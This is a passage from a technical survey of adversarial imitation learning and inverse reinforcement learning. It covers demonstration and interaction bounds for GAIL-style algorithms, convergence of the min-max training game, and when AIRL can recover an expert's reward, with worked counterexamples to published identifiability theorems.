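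Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for large N and any estimator, every neighbourhood contains some θ for which the weighted squared error is at least a constant times βd/N with probability at least one half. Knowing roughly where θ lies therefore does not help. With deterministic dynamics, this lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so no other method can do fundamentally better. With random dynamics, the randomness in the transitions adds noise to the min-max estimate. They expect maximum likelihood to avoid this extra error, but its loss is not convex, so it is unknown whether any practical algorithm reaches the lower bound.

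Foster and colleagues obtain the same d/N rate for cloning with a d-dimensional log-linear policy, so the better method is the one whose class is simpler and still contains the expert. If an expert in a maze with a thousand junctions trades off distance against mud, the reward has one unknown weight, but a policy class that ignores this structure requires learning a separate choice at each junction. In this case, IRL needs far fewer demonstrations. A rule such as always following the right-hand wall is easy to clone, but if no reward in the class makes it optimal, IRL will learn a different policy however much data it has. Unlike cloning, IRL also needs a model of the dynamics or interaction with the environment.

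The results above are for linear rewards. For more general reward classes, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, prove a 1/N rate for an adversarial method and bound how much interaction it needs. Their criterion includes penalties on both the reward and the policy, so it is not the ordinary imitation gap, and the 1/√N limit for stochastic experts still holds.

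A reward class can also help when actions are continuous, which may be its most relevant benefit for Hopper. A deterministic learner whose motor commands are off by a thousandth will never exactly repeat the expert's trajectory. By the measure that Foster and colleagues use, it disagrees with the expert from the first step, so their bound guarantees nothing. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues that when trajectories are this hard to match, cloning with smooth policies can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the horizon. In min-max IRL, if the true reward is in the class, the learner only has to match the expert's average feature totals, not its trajectories. Errors then do not compound, although the imitation gap falls as 1/√N, which is slower than 1/N, plus a bias that shrinks with the entropy weight.

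## Whether training reaches the solution, and what interaction it costs

The demonstration bound of Chen and colleagues includes a term ε for how far training falls short of the best available match to the demonstrations. Adding demonstrations does not make ε small. Its size depends on whether alternating updates of the policy and the discriminator converge to a useful solution, and on how many episodes the learner can run in the environment.

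### Why the game is hard to solve

Training would be fairly easy if the learner could choose its occupancies directly. With the simplified loss that drops the logarithms and a reward that is linear in its parameters, the imitation gap is linear in both the occupancies and the reward parameters. The possible occupancies also form a convex set, so training becomes a convex-concave game, which standard methods solve with guarantees.

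A policy network, however, outputs action probabilities for each state, and occupancies depend on products of these probabilities. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 only if the learner chooses action a in both of two successive states. If it does so with probabilities x and y, its return is xy. The policies (0, 0) and (1, 1) have returns of 0 and 1, but the policy halfway between them has a return of ¼ instead of ½, so the learner's loss is not convex in its policy. Neural networks make both sides of the game even more irregular.

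Theorems about such games use "convergence" in several senses. Chen and colleagues prove that training reaches a nearly stationary point, where the gradients of both sides almost vanish, but this can also happen at a bad policy. In the three-state example, a network would typically compute the probability p of choosing a as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u is the network's output. The slope of the return with respect to u is then proportional to p(1 − p). At p = 0.001, the agent's return is −4.73, about as bad as possible, and the slope is 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5.

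Other theorems concern the average over all the policies that training passes through. If the discriminator gives a reward of w in A and −w in B, the expert's return minus the learner's is 9.47 × w × (0.858 − p). Suppose training starts at p = 0.75 and w = 0, and the learner and discriminator take small gradient steps of equal size. While p is below 0.858, w grows, and a positive w raises p. When p reaches 0.858, w is at its peak, so p overshoots to about 0.97. Then w turns negative, p falls back to 0.75, and the cycle repeats. The last policy can be anywhere on this cycle, but p averages 0.858 over a full cycle.

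An "averaged policy" in these theorems usually means that the learner draws one of its past policies at random at the start of each episode. Averaging the policies' action probabilities instead can change the return. In the task with return xy, choosing (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability gives an expected return of ½, while averaging their probabilities gives the policy (½, ½), whose expected return is ¼.

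Training reaches the solution in the strongest sense when the last policy converges. In the example, a penalty on w² is enough, because it damps the cycle until p settles at 0.858.

### Global convergence with a well-behaved reward class

The same kind of penalty is central to the broadest convergence result for GAIL, by Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*. They study the game

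min over π, max over α:  V(π_E, r_α) − V(π, r_α) − ψ(α),

where V is the discounted return, α the reward's parameters and ψ a penalty on them. Each round starts from a randomly chosen α, takes many gradient steps on it, and then takes one step on the policy. The policy step can be projected gradient descent, a Frank–Wolfe step (which moves part of the way towards the best policy for the current gradient), TRPO, or natural policy gradient.

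The main condition is that the objective is strongly concave in α, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so there is exactly one best reward against each policy. Guan and colleagues show that when the policy is a table of probabilities, the resulting loss has a steep downward slope in some feasible direction wherever it is well above its minimum, so it has no bad stationary points. For smooth parameterised policies, they analyse natural policy gradient, which instead handles the flat region at p = 0.001 by dividing the slope by p(1 − p), cancelling the factor that made it small.

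The other conditions are milder. The penalty must be smooth, the reward must change smoothly with α, and the agent must forget its starting state at a geometric rate under every policy. After n policy updates, the leading errors and the total samples needed for accuracy ε are:

| Policy update | Leading error | Samples, ignoring the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | 1/((1−γ)³√n) | 1/ε⁴ |
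| Frank–Wolfe | 1/((1−γ)³√n) | 1/ε⁴ |
| TRPO | 1/((1−γ)²√n) | 1/ε³ |
| TRPO with an entropy bonus | 1/((1−γ)³n) | 1/ε² |
| Natural policy gradient | 1/((1−γ)²√n), plus a fixed error from the policy class | 1/ε⁴ |

All five bounds concern the average loss over the n policies, so they guarantee that at least one of the policies is good, but not that the last one is. They are also impractical for planning how many samples to collect. For TRPO with an entropy bonus at γ = 0.99, ignoring constants and logarithms, guaranteeing an error of 1 takes 10⁶ policy updates, 10⁴ reward steps between each pair of updates, and 10⁸ samples per reward step, for a total of 10¹⁸ samples.

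Guan and colleagues say that a suitable penalty easily satisfies the concavity condition. This is true for rewards that are linear in α but doubtful for neural networks. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer changes a network's weights, but not its output or an ordinary weight penalty. A strongly concave objective has only one maximum, so all the units in a layer would have to be identical there. A penalty heavy enough to force this would reduce the layer to the equivalent of a single unit. It would also weaken the guarantee, because the bound on the unpenalised gap is ε plus the largest value of ψ.

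Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, analyze GAIL with extremely wide networks. Their policy and reward networks each have two layers, and training changes only the first, keeping its weights within a fixed distance of their random starting values. If a network has m hidden units, each unit typically moves by only about 1/√m of that distance. Few units then switch between active and inactive, so the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. With natural policy gradient updates, the largest gap under any reward in the class shrinks as 1/√n, down to an error that depends on how well the networks can represent the functions involved. The result requires a finite number of actions and depends on this near-linearity, which poorly describes networks that learn their own features.

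Convergence of the last policy itself requires a more specialized setting. In *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019) analyse linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of state and action, and the cost is quadratic in both. They prove that alternating gradient steps converge to a unique saddle point, a policy and cost that neither side can improve alone, and that the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Training must start from a policy that keeps the system stable. The cost must also change slowly relative to the policy, because a bad intermediate cost could otherwise produce a policy that lets the state grow without limit.

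The saddle point is unique because ψ is strongly convex, but ψ also generally moves it away from the expert's policy. If the learner's policy matched the expert's, the two cost terms would cancel and the best cost would be the one ψ penalises least. For this to be a saddle point, the expert would also have to be optimal for that cost, which is generally false. Without ψ, the saddle point recovers the expert's policy, but many costs may be consistent with that policy.

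### Learning unknown dynamics

In these analyses, the learner estimates gradients from its own trajectories, and the difficulty of exploration is left implicit in the constants. Other papers explicitly count the episodes the learner needs. In a state that the demonstrations don't cover, the learner must find out by trial which actions lead back to the expert's usual states. The standard solution is optimism, which means acting on the model of the environment that predicts the highest return among those that fit the data so far. The learner then either gets that return or collects data that rule the model out.

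*Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) bounds the average gap of its algorithm, OGAP, when dynamics and rewards are linear in d known features. With N demonstrations and K episodes of T steps, the bound is of order T²d^1.5/√K + T^1.5 d/√N. The second term does not depend on K, so more interaction cannot make up for a lack of demonstrations.

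The first guarantee for general function classes came from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*. Each round of their algorithm, OPT-AIL, does the following:

1. Run the current policy for one episode and add the trajectory to the data.
2. Choose a reward r_k by a no-regret method, using the scores of all past policies against the demonstrations.
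3. Fit a Q-function to r_k and all past data by minimising its Bellman error, the mismatch between Q(s,a) and the reward plus the best Q-value at the next state. Subtract from this loss a multiple of the value that Q predicts for the starting state, which favours optimistic Q-functions.
4. Take as the next policy π_k the one that always chooses the action with the highest Q-value.

After K rounds, the algorithm returns one of the K policies at random. To see why this works, write G(r, π) for the expert's return minus π's under reward r. The returned policy's expected gap is then

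average of [G(r_true, π_k) − G(r_k, π_k)] + average of G(r_k, π_k).

"No-regret" means that the chosen rewards separate expert and learner almost as well, on average, as any single fixed reward could. The true reward is one of the candidates, so the first average is small, up to sampling error. Steps 3 and 4 train each policy on the reward r_k, which makes the second average small. A no-regret method controls only averages over rounds, so the theorem covers a random past policy and not the last one.

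The theorem requires the reward class to contain the true reward, and the Q-class to contain the optimal Q-function for every candidate reward. The Q-class must also be closed under Bellman updates, meaning that for every candidate reward, computing one-step-ahead values from a function in the class gives another function in the class. Enlarging the class can break this condition, so a bigger network does not make the condition safer to assume. The environment must also have a small generalised eluder coefficient d, which measures how often a Q-function that fits all earlier data can badly mispredict a policy.

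For episodes of T = 1,000 steps and a target gap of 10% of the maximum return, the bound on the number of episodes is about 10⁸ × d, ignoring constants and logarithms. In experiments on eight simulated control tasks, OPT-AIL ran for 500,000 steps, or 500 episodes of that length. With a single demonstration, it was the only method tested that came near the expert on Finger Spin, Walker Run and Hopper Hop.

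Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reduce the amount of interaction needed by learning the dynamics. Their algorithm, MB-AIL, chooses rewards much as OPT-AIL does. It then keeps every dynamics model whose log-likelihood on the data is within a fixed margin of the best, and searches jointly over policies and the remaining models for the pair with the highest predicted return. It again returns a random past policy.

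The numbers of demonstrations and episodes that MB-AIL needs depend on the variance of returns instead of the horizon. If the total reward of an episode is at most 1, MB-AIL needs of order σ_E² log|R|/ε² demonstrations, where |R| measures the size of the reward class and σ_E² is the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in it. In a deterministic system with a deterministic expert, this variance is zero and the number of demonstrations falls to order log|R|/ε. The number of episodes K still grows as 1/ε², because the error of the no-regret method shrinks only as 1/√K.

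When the expert is deterministic and the dynamics are random, cloning needs on the order of 1/ε demonstrations, while MB-AIL needs on the order of 1/ε². Cloning only has to copy the expert's actions, but MB-AIL compares returns, and the demonstrated returns vary with the random dynamics.

Li and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least on the order of σ² log²|P| e⁻ᴺ/ε² episodes on some problems, where N is the number of demonstrations, |P| the number of candidate dynamics, and σ² the largest variance of any policy's return. With ten demonstrations, e⁻ᴺ is already about 1/22,000, so the bound shows that interaction is unavoidable when there are very few demonstrations but gives little information about larger datasets.

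The benefit of learning a model seems to grow with task difficulty. With 64 demonstrations, MB-AIL scored 3,451 on Hopper against GAIL's 3,212, but on Humanoid, a much more complex simulated body, it scored 5,816 against 1,614 for GAIL and 2,014 for OPT-AIL. The expert scored 5,885. These are averages over three seeds, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the model from that of optimism.

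### The faster rate and what it bounds

Zhou and colleagues reduce both requirements to 1/ε, but for a different criterion. Their algorithm, Dually Regularized AIL, adds two penalties to the game. The first is α/2 times the squared reward, averaged over a mixture of expert and learner occupancies and summed over the episode. The second is τ times the KL divergence between the learner's action distribution and that of a fixed reference policy. If the reference policy is uniform, the second penalty is the usual entropy bonus up to a constant.

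In each round, the algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode and estimates Q-values by regression on all past transitions. It adds a bonus wherever functions that match on the past data could still differ. The new policy has a closed form, in which each action's reference probability is multiplied by exp(Q/τ) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. After running that policy for one episode, the algorithm adjusts the reward, in steps that shrink as evidence accumulates. It returns a past policy chosen at random and the average of the rewards.

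The penalties speed up learning because they add curvature to both sides' objectives. Near the optimum of a curved function, a small error in position changes the value only in proportion to the square of the error. For fixed α and τ, the gap of the regularised game is therefore of order 1/K + 1/N. That gap is the total amount the two sides could still gain by deviating, with the penalties included.

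The step back to the ordinary imitation gap follows from the definitions. If the regularised gap is at most ε, then under every reward in the class

ordinary gap ≤ ε + αT/2 + τ × KL(expert‖reference),

where the KL term adds up the divergence along the expert's episodes and rewards lie between −1 and 1. More data shrink only ε. With T = 1,000 and α = 1, the reward penalty alone allows a gap of 500. Reducing α to 0.01 brings this down to 5, but with equal weight on expert and learner occupancies the demonstration bound then rises about 45-fold. To reach an ordinary gap of order ε, α has to shrink in proportion to ε/T, and the number of demonstrations is again of order T²/ε², as for OPT-AIL. The interaction cost likewise returns to 1/ε² if τ has to shrink with ε. A cloned policy as the reference can help here, because it makes the last term small from the start.

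The table gives each algorithm's data requirements when rewards are at most 1 in size per step, omitting logarithms of T, K and N and lower-order terms. It includes MB-TAIL, an earlier algorithm for problems with M states and L actions, because Xu and colleagues cite its data requirements as the lowest known in that setting. Here d is each analysis's own measure of how hard the environment is to explore, and |Q| and |F| are the sizes of the classes of value functions.

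| Algorithm | Setting | Demonstrations | Episodes | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MB-TAIL | tabular, deterministic expert | T^1.5 M/ε | T³M²L/ε² | imitation gap |
| OGAP | linear | T³d²/ε² | T⁴d³/ε² | largest gap over the reward class, averaged over episodes |
| OPT-AIL | general | T² log\|R\|/ε² | T⁴d log(\|Q\|\|R\|)/ε² | imitation gap of a random past policy |
| MB-AIL | general | σ_E² log\|R\|/ε² | (T² + σ²(d log\|P\| + log\|R\|))/ε² | largest gap over the reward class, random past policy |
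| Dually Regularized AIL | general, fixed α and τ | T log\|R\|/ε | T⁵d log\|F\|/(τε) | gap of the regularised game |

### The algorithms people run

The versions of GAIL and AIRL that practitioners run match none of these algorithms. Ho and Ermon's loop takes one discriminator step per policy step, explores only through the randomness of the policy, and returns the last policy. AIRL's loop is similar. Neither has an optimism bonus or the exact planning step that MB-AIL's analysis assumes. Even the neural version of OPT-AIL, which keeps an optimism term in its loss, replaces each minimisation with a single gradient step and no longer draws from past policies. For MB-AIL, Li and colleagues suggest training several models to approximate the set of plausible dynamics.

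One of these differences, the number of reward steps per policy step, may matter less than others. On the Acrobot, MountainCar and Hopper tasks, Chen and colleagues found similar performance with one reward step and with ten. They also found that a fully trained reward network scored slightly higher than one in which only the last layer was trained, which is the case their theorem covers, but its training was less stable and took longer.

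Many implementations train the discriminator on data from all past policies instead of only the current one. This reuses data but seems to optimise the wrong objective. Xu and colleagues give a theoretical justification, pointing out that it is essentially what a standard no-regret method would do. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) analyses such data reuse directly for tabular problems.

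*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that earlier convergence theory assumes a random initial policy and reward, although practitioners often warm-start the policy or reward. Practitioners also use a far wider range of setups than any theorem covers, and *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) needed more than 50 hyperparameters to span that range. Instability remains a practical problem, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) tries to reduce it by having a language model search for better ways to turn the discriminator's output into a reward.

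The optimisation error of a single trained policy can be partly measured without a theorem, by freezing the policy and training a new discriminator against it. If the new discriminator separates the learner from the expert on held-out data, training had not finished. If it does not, the two policies may still differ in ways the discriminator cannot represent.

### What convergence leaves open about the discriminator

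AIRL users want the reward as well as the policy, but none of the theorems above covers AIRL's own discriminator, which contains the current policy. In addition, the identity f = log π_E holds only if the last policy and the last discriminator are both at the optimum, which a good average policy does not guarantee. In the cycling example, the average policy matches the expert exactly, but w is negative half the time, so a reward saved at a random moment has an even chance of ranking B above A. Averaging the rewards doesn't help, because w averages zero.

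In Guan and colleagues' game, as in GAIL, the reward can become uninformative as the learner approaches the expert. If the reward is linear in its features, with weights α, and the penalty is μ/2 times the squared length of α, then the best α is the expert's discounted feature totals minus the learner's, all divided by μ. This α goes to zero as the learner's totals approach the expert's.

Dually Regularized AIL comes closer to a guarantee for the reward, because its theorem covers the averaged reward as well as the policy. Its entropy bonus also keeps the reward from vanishing, as GAIL's does when λ is above zero. But many rewards explain the expert equally well, and the penalty favours the smallest. In a discounted version of this game on the three-state example, with τ = 1, a uniform reference and a very weak reward penalty, the solution gives a reward of 0.13 both for choosing a and for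 leaving A, and −0.81 both for choosing b and for leaving B. A learner trained on this reward in the original environment chooses a with probability 0.858, exactly as the expert does. With the doors swapped, it chooses a with probability 0.52, compared with 0.14 under the true reward.

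## When AIRL recovers the expert's reward from one environment

When training succeeds completely, the learner has the expert's policy, the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, and f equals log π_E. f then contains only the expert's action probabilities. Kang points out that economists have long obtained the same information directly from how often people make each choice, without adversarial training. Whether the reward can be recovered from these probabilities depends on the environment and on what one assumes about the reward, and more demonstrations don't change that.

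Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much is missing. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. Then the reward

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)|s,a]

makes that policy optimal with v as its value function, and no other reward does both. In the earlier example, where doors a and b lead from S to A and B, setting v = 0 gives AIRL's f, and setting v = V gives the true reward. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries, but the action probabilities supply only n(k−1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, one per state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions: potential shaping is the only freedom, apart from arbitrary changes to state-action pairs that the expert never visits.

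AIRL tries to remove this freedom by assuming that the true reward depends only on the state. This leaves n unknowns, and n(k−1) observations seem enough to determine them. Fu and colleagues give three theorems about when this works.

### The three theorems

Theorem 5.1 assumes that the dynamics are decomposable, meaning that every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The theorem also assumes that the true reward r(s) and the learned reward r′(s) depend only on the state and have the same optimal policy. Under these assumptions, r′ is disentangled with respect to all dynamics, meaning that it gives the right policy in any new environment with the same states.

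The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same optimal policy have Q-values that differ only by some function f(s) of the state. (This f is unrelated to the discriminator's.) Substituting Q′ = Q − f and V′ = V − f into the closed form for Q gives

r′(s) = r(s) + γ E[f(s′)|s,a] − f(s).

Only the expectation in this equation can depend on the action, so it must be the same for every action. Fu and colleagues conclude that f has the same value at all states that can follow s. Decomposability links all the states through a chain of such shared values, so f is then a constant c, and r′ = r − (1−γ)c.

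This argument is correct when the dynamics are deterministic. The two-door example shows what happens without decomposability. A and B are linked because both can follow S, but S is not linked to either, because it is the only state that can follow them. The demonstrations therefore determine that A is worth 2 more than B, but not how much S is worth. Changing the reward of S from 0 to 5 leaves the expert's policy unchanged, since every policy spends the same share of its time there. Suppose a new environment lets the agent stay in S. Without an entropy bonus, an agent with the altered reward stays there forever and earns a true return of 0, when it could have earned 4.74 by going back and forth to A. If the expert had also been able to stay in S, all three states would have been linked, and the demonstrations would have ruled out the altered reward.

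*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the more familiar example of a grid coloured like a chessboard, where every move goes to an adjacent square. Every move from a white square leads to a black one, so white squares are linked only to white squares, and black only to black. Here too, adding an action that leaves the agent in place solves the problem. Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments are decomposable. Gleave and Toyer say they could not determine whether standard robot simulations and Atari games are decomposable.

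Theorem C.1 is about AIRL itself. It assumes a state-only true reward, deterministic and decomposable dynamics, and a discriminator of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) that has reached its optimum. At that optimum the discriminator's function equals the advantage, which under deterministic dynamics is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting the two equal and collecting the terms in s on one side gives

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ [V(s′) − h(s′)].

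The left side does not depend on which state comes next, so V − h has the same value for all successors of s and, through the links, for all states. Hence h = V + c and g = r + (1−γ)c, so g equals the true reward up to a constant. The constant is harmless as long as the agent cannot change how long an episode lasts. If it can, a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, and a negative one favors ending it early.

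Theorem 5.2, intended as a converse, is false as worded. Under it, any reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. The proof is a single example, swapping the doors, in which a reward stored by state and action sends the agent the wrong way. This does not prove that all such rewards fail. The shaped reward r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), stored as a function of both states, depends on the next state and still gives the right policy under all dynamics, which Gleave and Toyer state as a theorem. So if g is correct, reusing AIRL's whole function g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) is as safe as reusing g alone.

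A narrower version of Theorem 5.2 is true. Suppose the true reward is state-only and the learned one depends on the state and action. In dynamics where all actions have identical effects, an agent with an entropy bonus chooses uniformly at random under the true reward. It does the same under the learned reward only if all actions in a state have the same reward, which makes the learned reward state-only too.

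| | State-only true reward | Decomposable dynamics | Deterministic dynamics | Optimal discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 5.1 | yes | yes | not stated, but needed | no, but the learned reward must reproduce the expert's policy exactly |
| Theorem 5.2 | yes, implicitly | no | no | no |
| Theorem C.1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### A counterexample with random transitions

Theorem 5.1 does not state that the dynamics must be deterministic, but it fails without that assumption. One counterexample has three new states, A, B and C, and two actions. From every state, action 1 leads to A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, and action 2 leads to them with probabilities 0.433, 0.433 and 0.133. Every state can lead to all three in one step, so all three are linked and the dynamics are decomposable.

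Let the true rewards of A, B and C be (0, 0, 1). The chances of where the agent goes next do not depend on where it is now, so V(s) is r(s) plus a constant. With γ = 0.9, the difference between the Q-values of the two actions is therefore

0.9 × [0.2 r(C) − 0.1 r(A) − 0.1 r(B)] = 0.18

in every state, and the expert chooses action 1 with probability 0.545.

The rewards (−1, 0, 0.5) also give 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.18. The policies are therefore identical, and even unlimited demonstrations could not be used to distinguish the two sets of rewards. The second set is not the first plus a constant, because it gives A a lower reward than B, while their true rewards are equal.

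The learned and true rewards favor different actions once the dynamics change. Suppose that in a new environment one action always leads to B, and the other leads to A or C with equal chance. Going to B is worth 0 under both rewards, but the second action is worth 0.5 per step under the true rewards and −0.25 under the learned ones. Without an entropy bonus, an agent that optimizes the learned rewards always goes to B. It loses 0.5 on every step after the first, or 0.5 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5 in all, which is everything it could have earned from its choices. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the loss is only about 0.75, because an agent chooses quite randomly under either set of rewards.

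The proof wrongly moves from averages to individual states. The equation requires E[f(s′)] to be the same for both actions, and Fu and colleagues infer that f is the same for all possible next states. But in this example, f = (1, 0, 0.5) averages 0.5 under both actions without being constant. With deterministic dynamics, each average is over a single state, so the inference is valid.

### The exact condition

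The correct condition follows from the same equation. If some non-constant f has an expected next value that is the same for all actions in every state, then r + γE[f(s′)] − f(s) is a state-only reward with the expert's policy. It also differs from r by more than a constant. Where f is largest, the added term is at most −(1−γ) times the maximum of f, and where f is smallest, it is at least −(1−γ) times the minimum, so the term cannot be equal in both places when γ < 1. Conversely, if only constant functions have this property, r′ must equal r up to a constant. A single environment therefore identifies a state-only reward exactly when

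only constant functions f have an expected next value that is the same for all actions in every state.

Cao and colleagues prove this in matrix form, and Kang states an equivalent condition. In a small environment with known dynamics, one can check the condition directly by subtracting, for each state, one chosen action's next-state probabilities from those of each other action and stacking the resulting rows into a matrix. The reward is identifiable if the matrix has rank n − 1, where n is the number of states. In the counterexample, every row is proportional to (−1, −1, 2), so the rank is 1 when it should be 2. Adding a third action with probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) would raise the rank to 2.

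Cao and colleagues also show that decomposability is necessary under any dynamics, because if the states fall into separate groups of linked states, a function with a different value for each group satisfies the equation. Decomposability is sufficient if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states. The counterexample does not meet the second condition because it has two actions and three possible next states. Cao and colleagues also criticise the original definition as vague about the role of actions. It links two states even if a single action leads to both by chance, so an environment with only one action can be decomposable although the expert never makes a choice. The three-state counterexample shows that requiring two different actions would not fix the definition.

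The same equations test the assumption that the reward is state-only. For a given policy, such a reward exists only if some function v satisfies

log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = γ (E[v(s′)|s,a] − E[v(s′)|s,a₀])

for all states and actions, where a₀ is any fixed action. In the counterexample the right side is the same in every state, so an expert who chose action 1 55% of the time in A and 70% of the time in B could not be maximising any state-only reward plus entropy. Passing the test does not prove that the true reward is state-only, because a reward that depends on actions may produce the same policy.

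Barely satisfying the condition helps little with finite data. Suppose that, in state A alone, action 2 has probabilities 0.443, 0.423 and 0.133. The matrix then has rank 2, and the condition holds. But (0, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 0.5) imply log-odds for action 1 in A that differ by only about 0.009. The demonstrations would need about 50,000 visits to A to reduce the standard error of the log-odds to that size. Cao and colleagues say more generally that the matrix should be well-conditioned, meaning that it should not shrink any direction except the constant one nearly to zero.

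### Text generation and other environments without links

Text generation has deterministic dynamics, as required, but violates decomposability about as badly as possible. The state is the text so far, and each action appends a token, which is a word or part of a word. Every text therefore has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token. Two texts are linked only if they differ in the last token alone, and following a chain of links reaches no other texts. "Very good" is linked to "very bad", but not to "not bad" or to "very".

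The function f can then take a separate value for each such group. For example, if each word is one token, f could be 5 for every two-word text that begins with "very" and 0 for all other texts. With γ = 0.9, the reward r + γf(s′) − f(s) then adds 4.5 to the reward of "very" and subtracts 5 from the reward of each of those two-word texts. The two changes cancel once the second is discounted by one step, so an expert writer would make the same choices. The discounted sum of the learned reward over the whole text still ranks texts correctly. But if the reward is applied only to the final text, it lowers the score of "very good" by 5 relative to "quite good", which the demonstrations don't support.

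Including a step counter in the state causes the same problem. States at step 6 can only follow states at step 5, so no link connects states at different times. It is easy to add a counter by accident, for instance by including the remaining time in a robot's observations.

### Other assumptions that identify the reward

A fixed episode length can provide information about the reward that AIRL does not use. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study deterministic problems with fixed-length episodes, where the reward function does not change over time but the expert's policy may change as the end approaches. Cao and colleagues extend their result to random transitions and to a known reward for the final state.

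A deadline helps because an expert has no future to consider at the last step, so how often it chooses each action there reveals the differences between the immediate rewards. At earlier steps, its choices also depend on future rewards, and how those choices change with the time remaining reveals how the states compare. With deterministic dynamics, a long enough episode identifies even a reward that depends on actions, up to a constant, if random actions can take the agent from any state to any other and the lengths of the possible round trips have no common factor greater than 1.

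This is a different requirement from decomposability. In an example by Cao and colleagues, A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. No state leads to both A and another state, so the environment is not decomposable and AIRL's theorem does not apply. But round trips from A take either two or three steps, and an episode of seven steps is enough to identify the reward. In the two-door example, every round trip takes an even number of steps, so a deadline does not help and the reward of S remains unknown. AIRL learns one policy and one reward function for all steps, so it could not use the deadline in either case unless one added the time to the state. One would also have to keep the time out of g to preserve the assumption of a reward that does not change over time.

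Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state instead. Kang explains the method, which goes back to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). If the chosen action a₀ has a reward of zero, then

V(s) = γ E[V(s′)|s,a₀] − log π(a₀|s),

which contains no unknown reward and has a unique solution for V. With V known, the formula at the start of this section gives the reward of every other action. The method allows random transitions and rewards that depend on actions, and it does not need decomposability. In Kang's example, a manager decides when to replace bus engines, and replacing the engine serves as a₀.

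Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it can represent any preferences that the expert's behaviour reveals. That is true in the original environment, but a wrong value for the reference action's reward matters when the dynamics change. In the two-door example, if we assign a reward of zero to leaving A, leaving B and choosing b, the method returns a reward of 1.8 for choosing a. This reward reproduces the expert's policy exactly, but it sends the agent to the wrong state when the doors are swapped. The assumption is therefore useful only if someone knows the reward of the reference action.

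### The rank condition of Zhang and colleagues

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing decomposability with a simpler condition, which *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) develops further. Both papers average the transition probabilities over the expert's choice of actions to get a matrix P of state-to-state probabilities. They claim that, as γ approaches 1, AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant if and only if P − I has rank n − 1, where I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states.

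The counterexample above satisfies this condition. Every row of P is (0.379, 0.379, 0.242), and P − I has rank 2, as required for three states. Yet the demonstrations fit the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 0.5) equally well for every γ between 0 and 1.

The proof goes wrong in two places. It defines b as the unknown error r′ − r and averages the equation b(s) = γE[f(s′)|s,a] − f(s) over actions, which gives (γP − I)f = b. It then solves for f with b = 0, which assumes that the learned reward is already correct, the very result the proof was supposed to establish. The averaging also discards the one constraint that could have helped, that E[f(s′)|s,a] must be the same for every action.

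The condition is not necessary either, as an example from Zhang, Liu and colleagues can show. The first and third of three states lead only to themselves, and the second leads to each of the three with probability 1/3. P − I then has rank 1, and they conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward. But P does not determine what each action does. Suppose each state has three actions, and each action in the second state leads with certainty to a different state. If all the true rewards are equal, the expert chooses uniformly and produces this P. Its uniform choices imply that the three states have equal values, and here equal values imply equal rewards. The demonstrations therefore identify the reward up to a constant.

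Suppose instead that every action in the second state leads to one of the three at random. P is the same, but the expert chooses uniformly whatever the rewards are, so the demonstrations contain no information about them. Since full recovery is possible in one case and no recovery in the other, no condition on P alone can determine whether the reward can be recovered.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou argue that large environments almost always satisfy their condition. They model an unknown P by drawing each row uniformly from all probability distributions over the n states. They then study the singular values of P − I, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. If a singular value is zero, the matrix maps vectors in that direction to zero. They prove that one singular value is exactly zero and that, with high probability, the others are within roughly n^(−1/4) of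 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states are consistent with this result.

The theorem about the singular values is correct, but recovering the reward depends on a different matrix, the difference between the transition matrices of two actions. If both matrices are random in this way, their difference has rank n − 1 with probability one, so the reward is identifiable in principle. But each action then spreads the agent almost evenly over all the states, so the actions hardly differ. By the same random-matrix estimates, the largest singular value of the difference is about 2.8/√n, or 0.06 for 2,500 states, and the smallest non-zero one is far smaller. In this model, recovering the reward therefore gets harder as the number of states grows.

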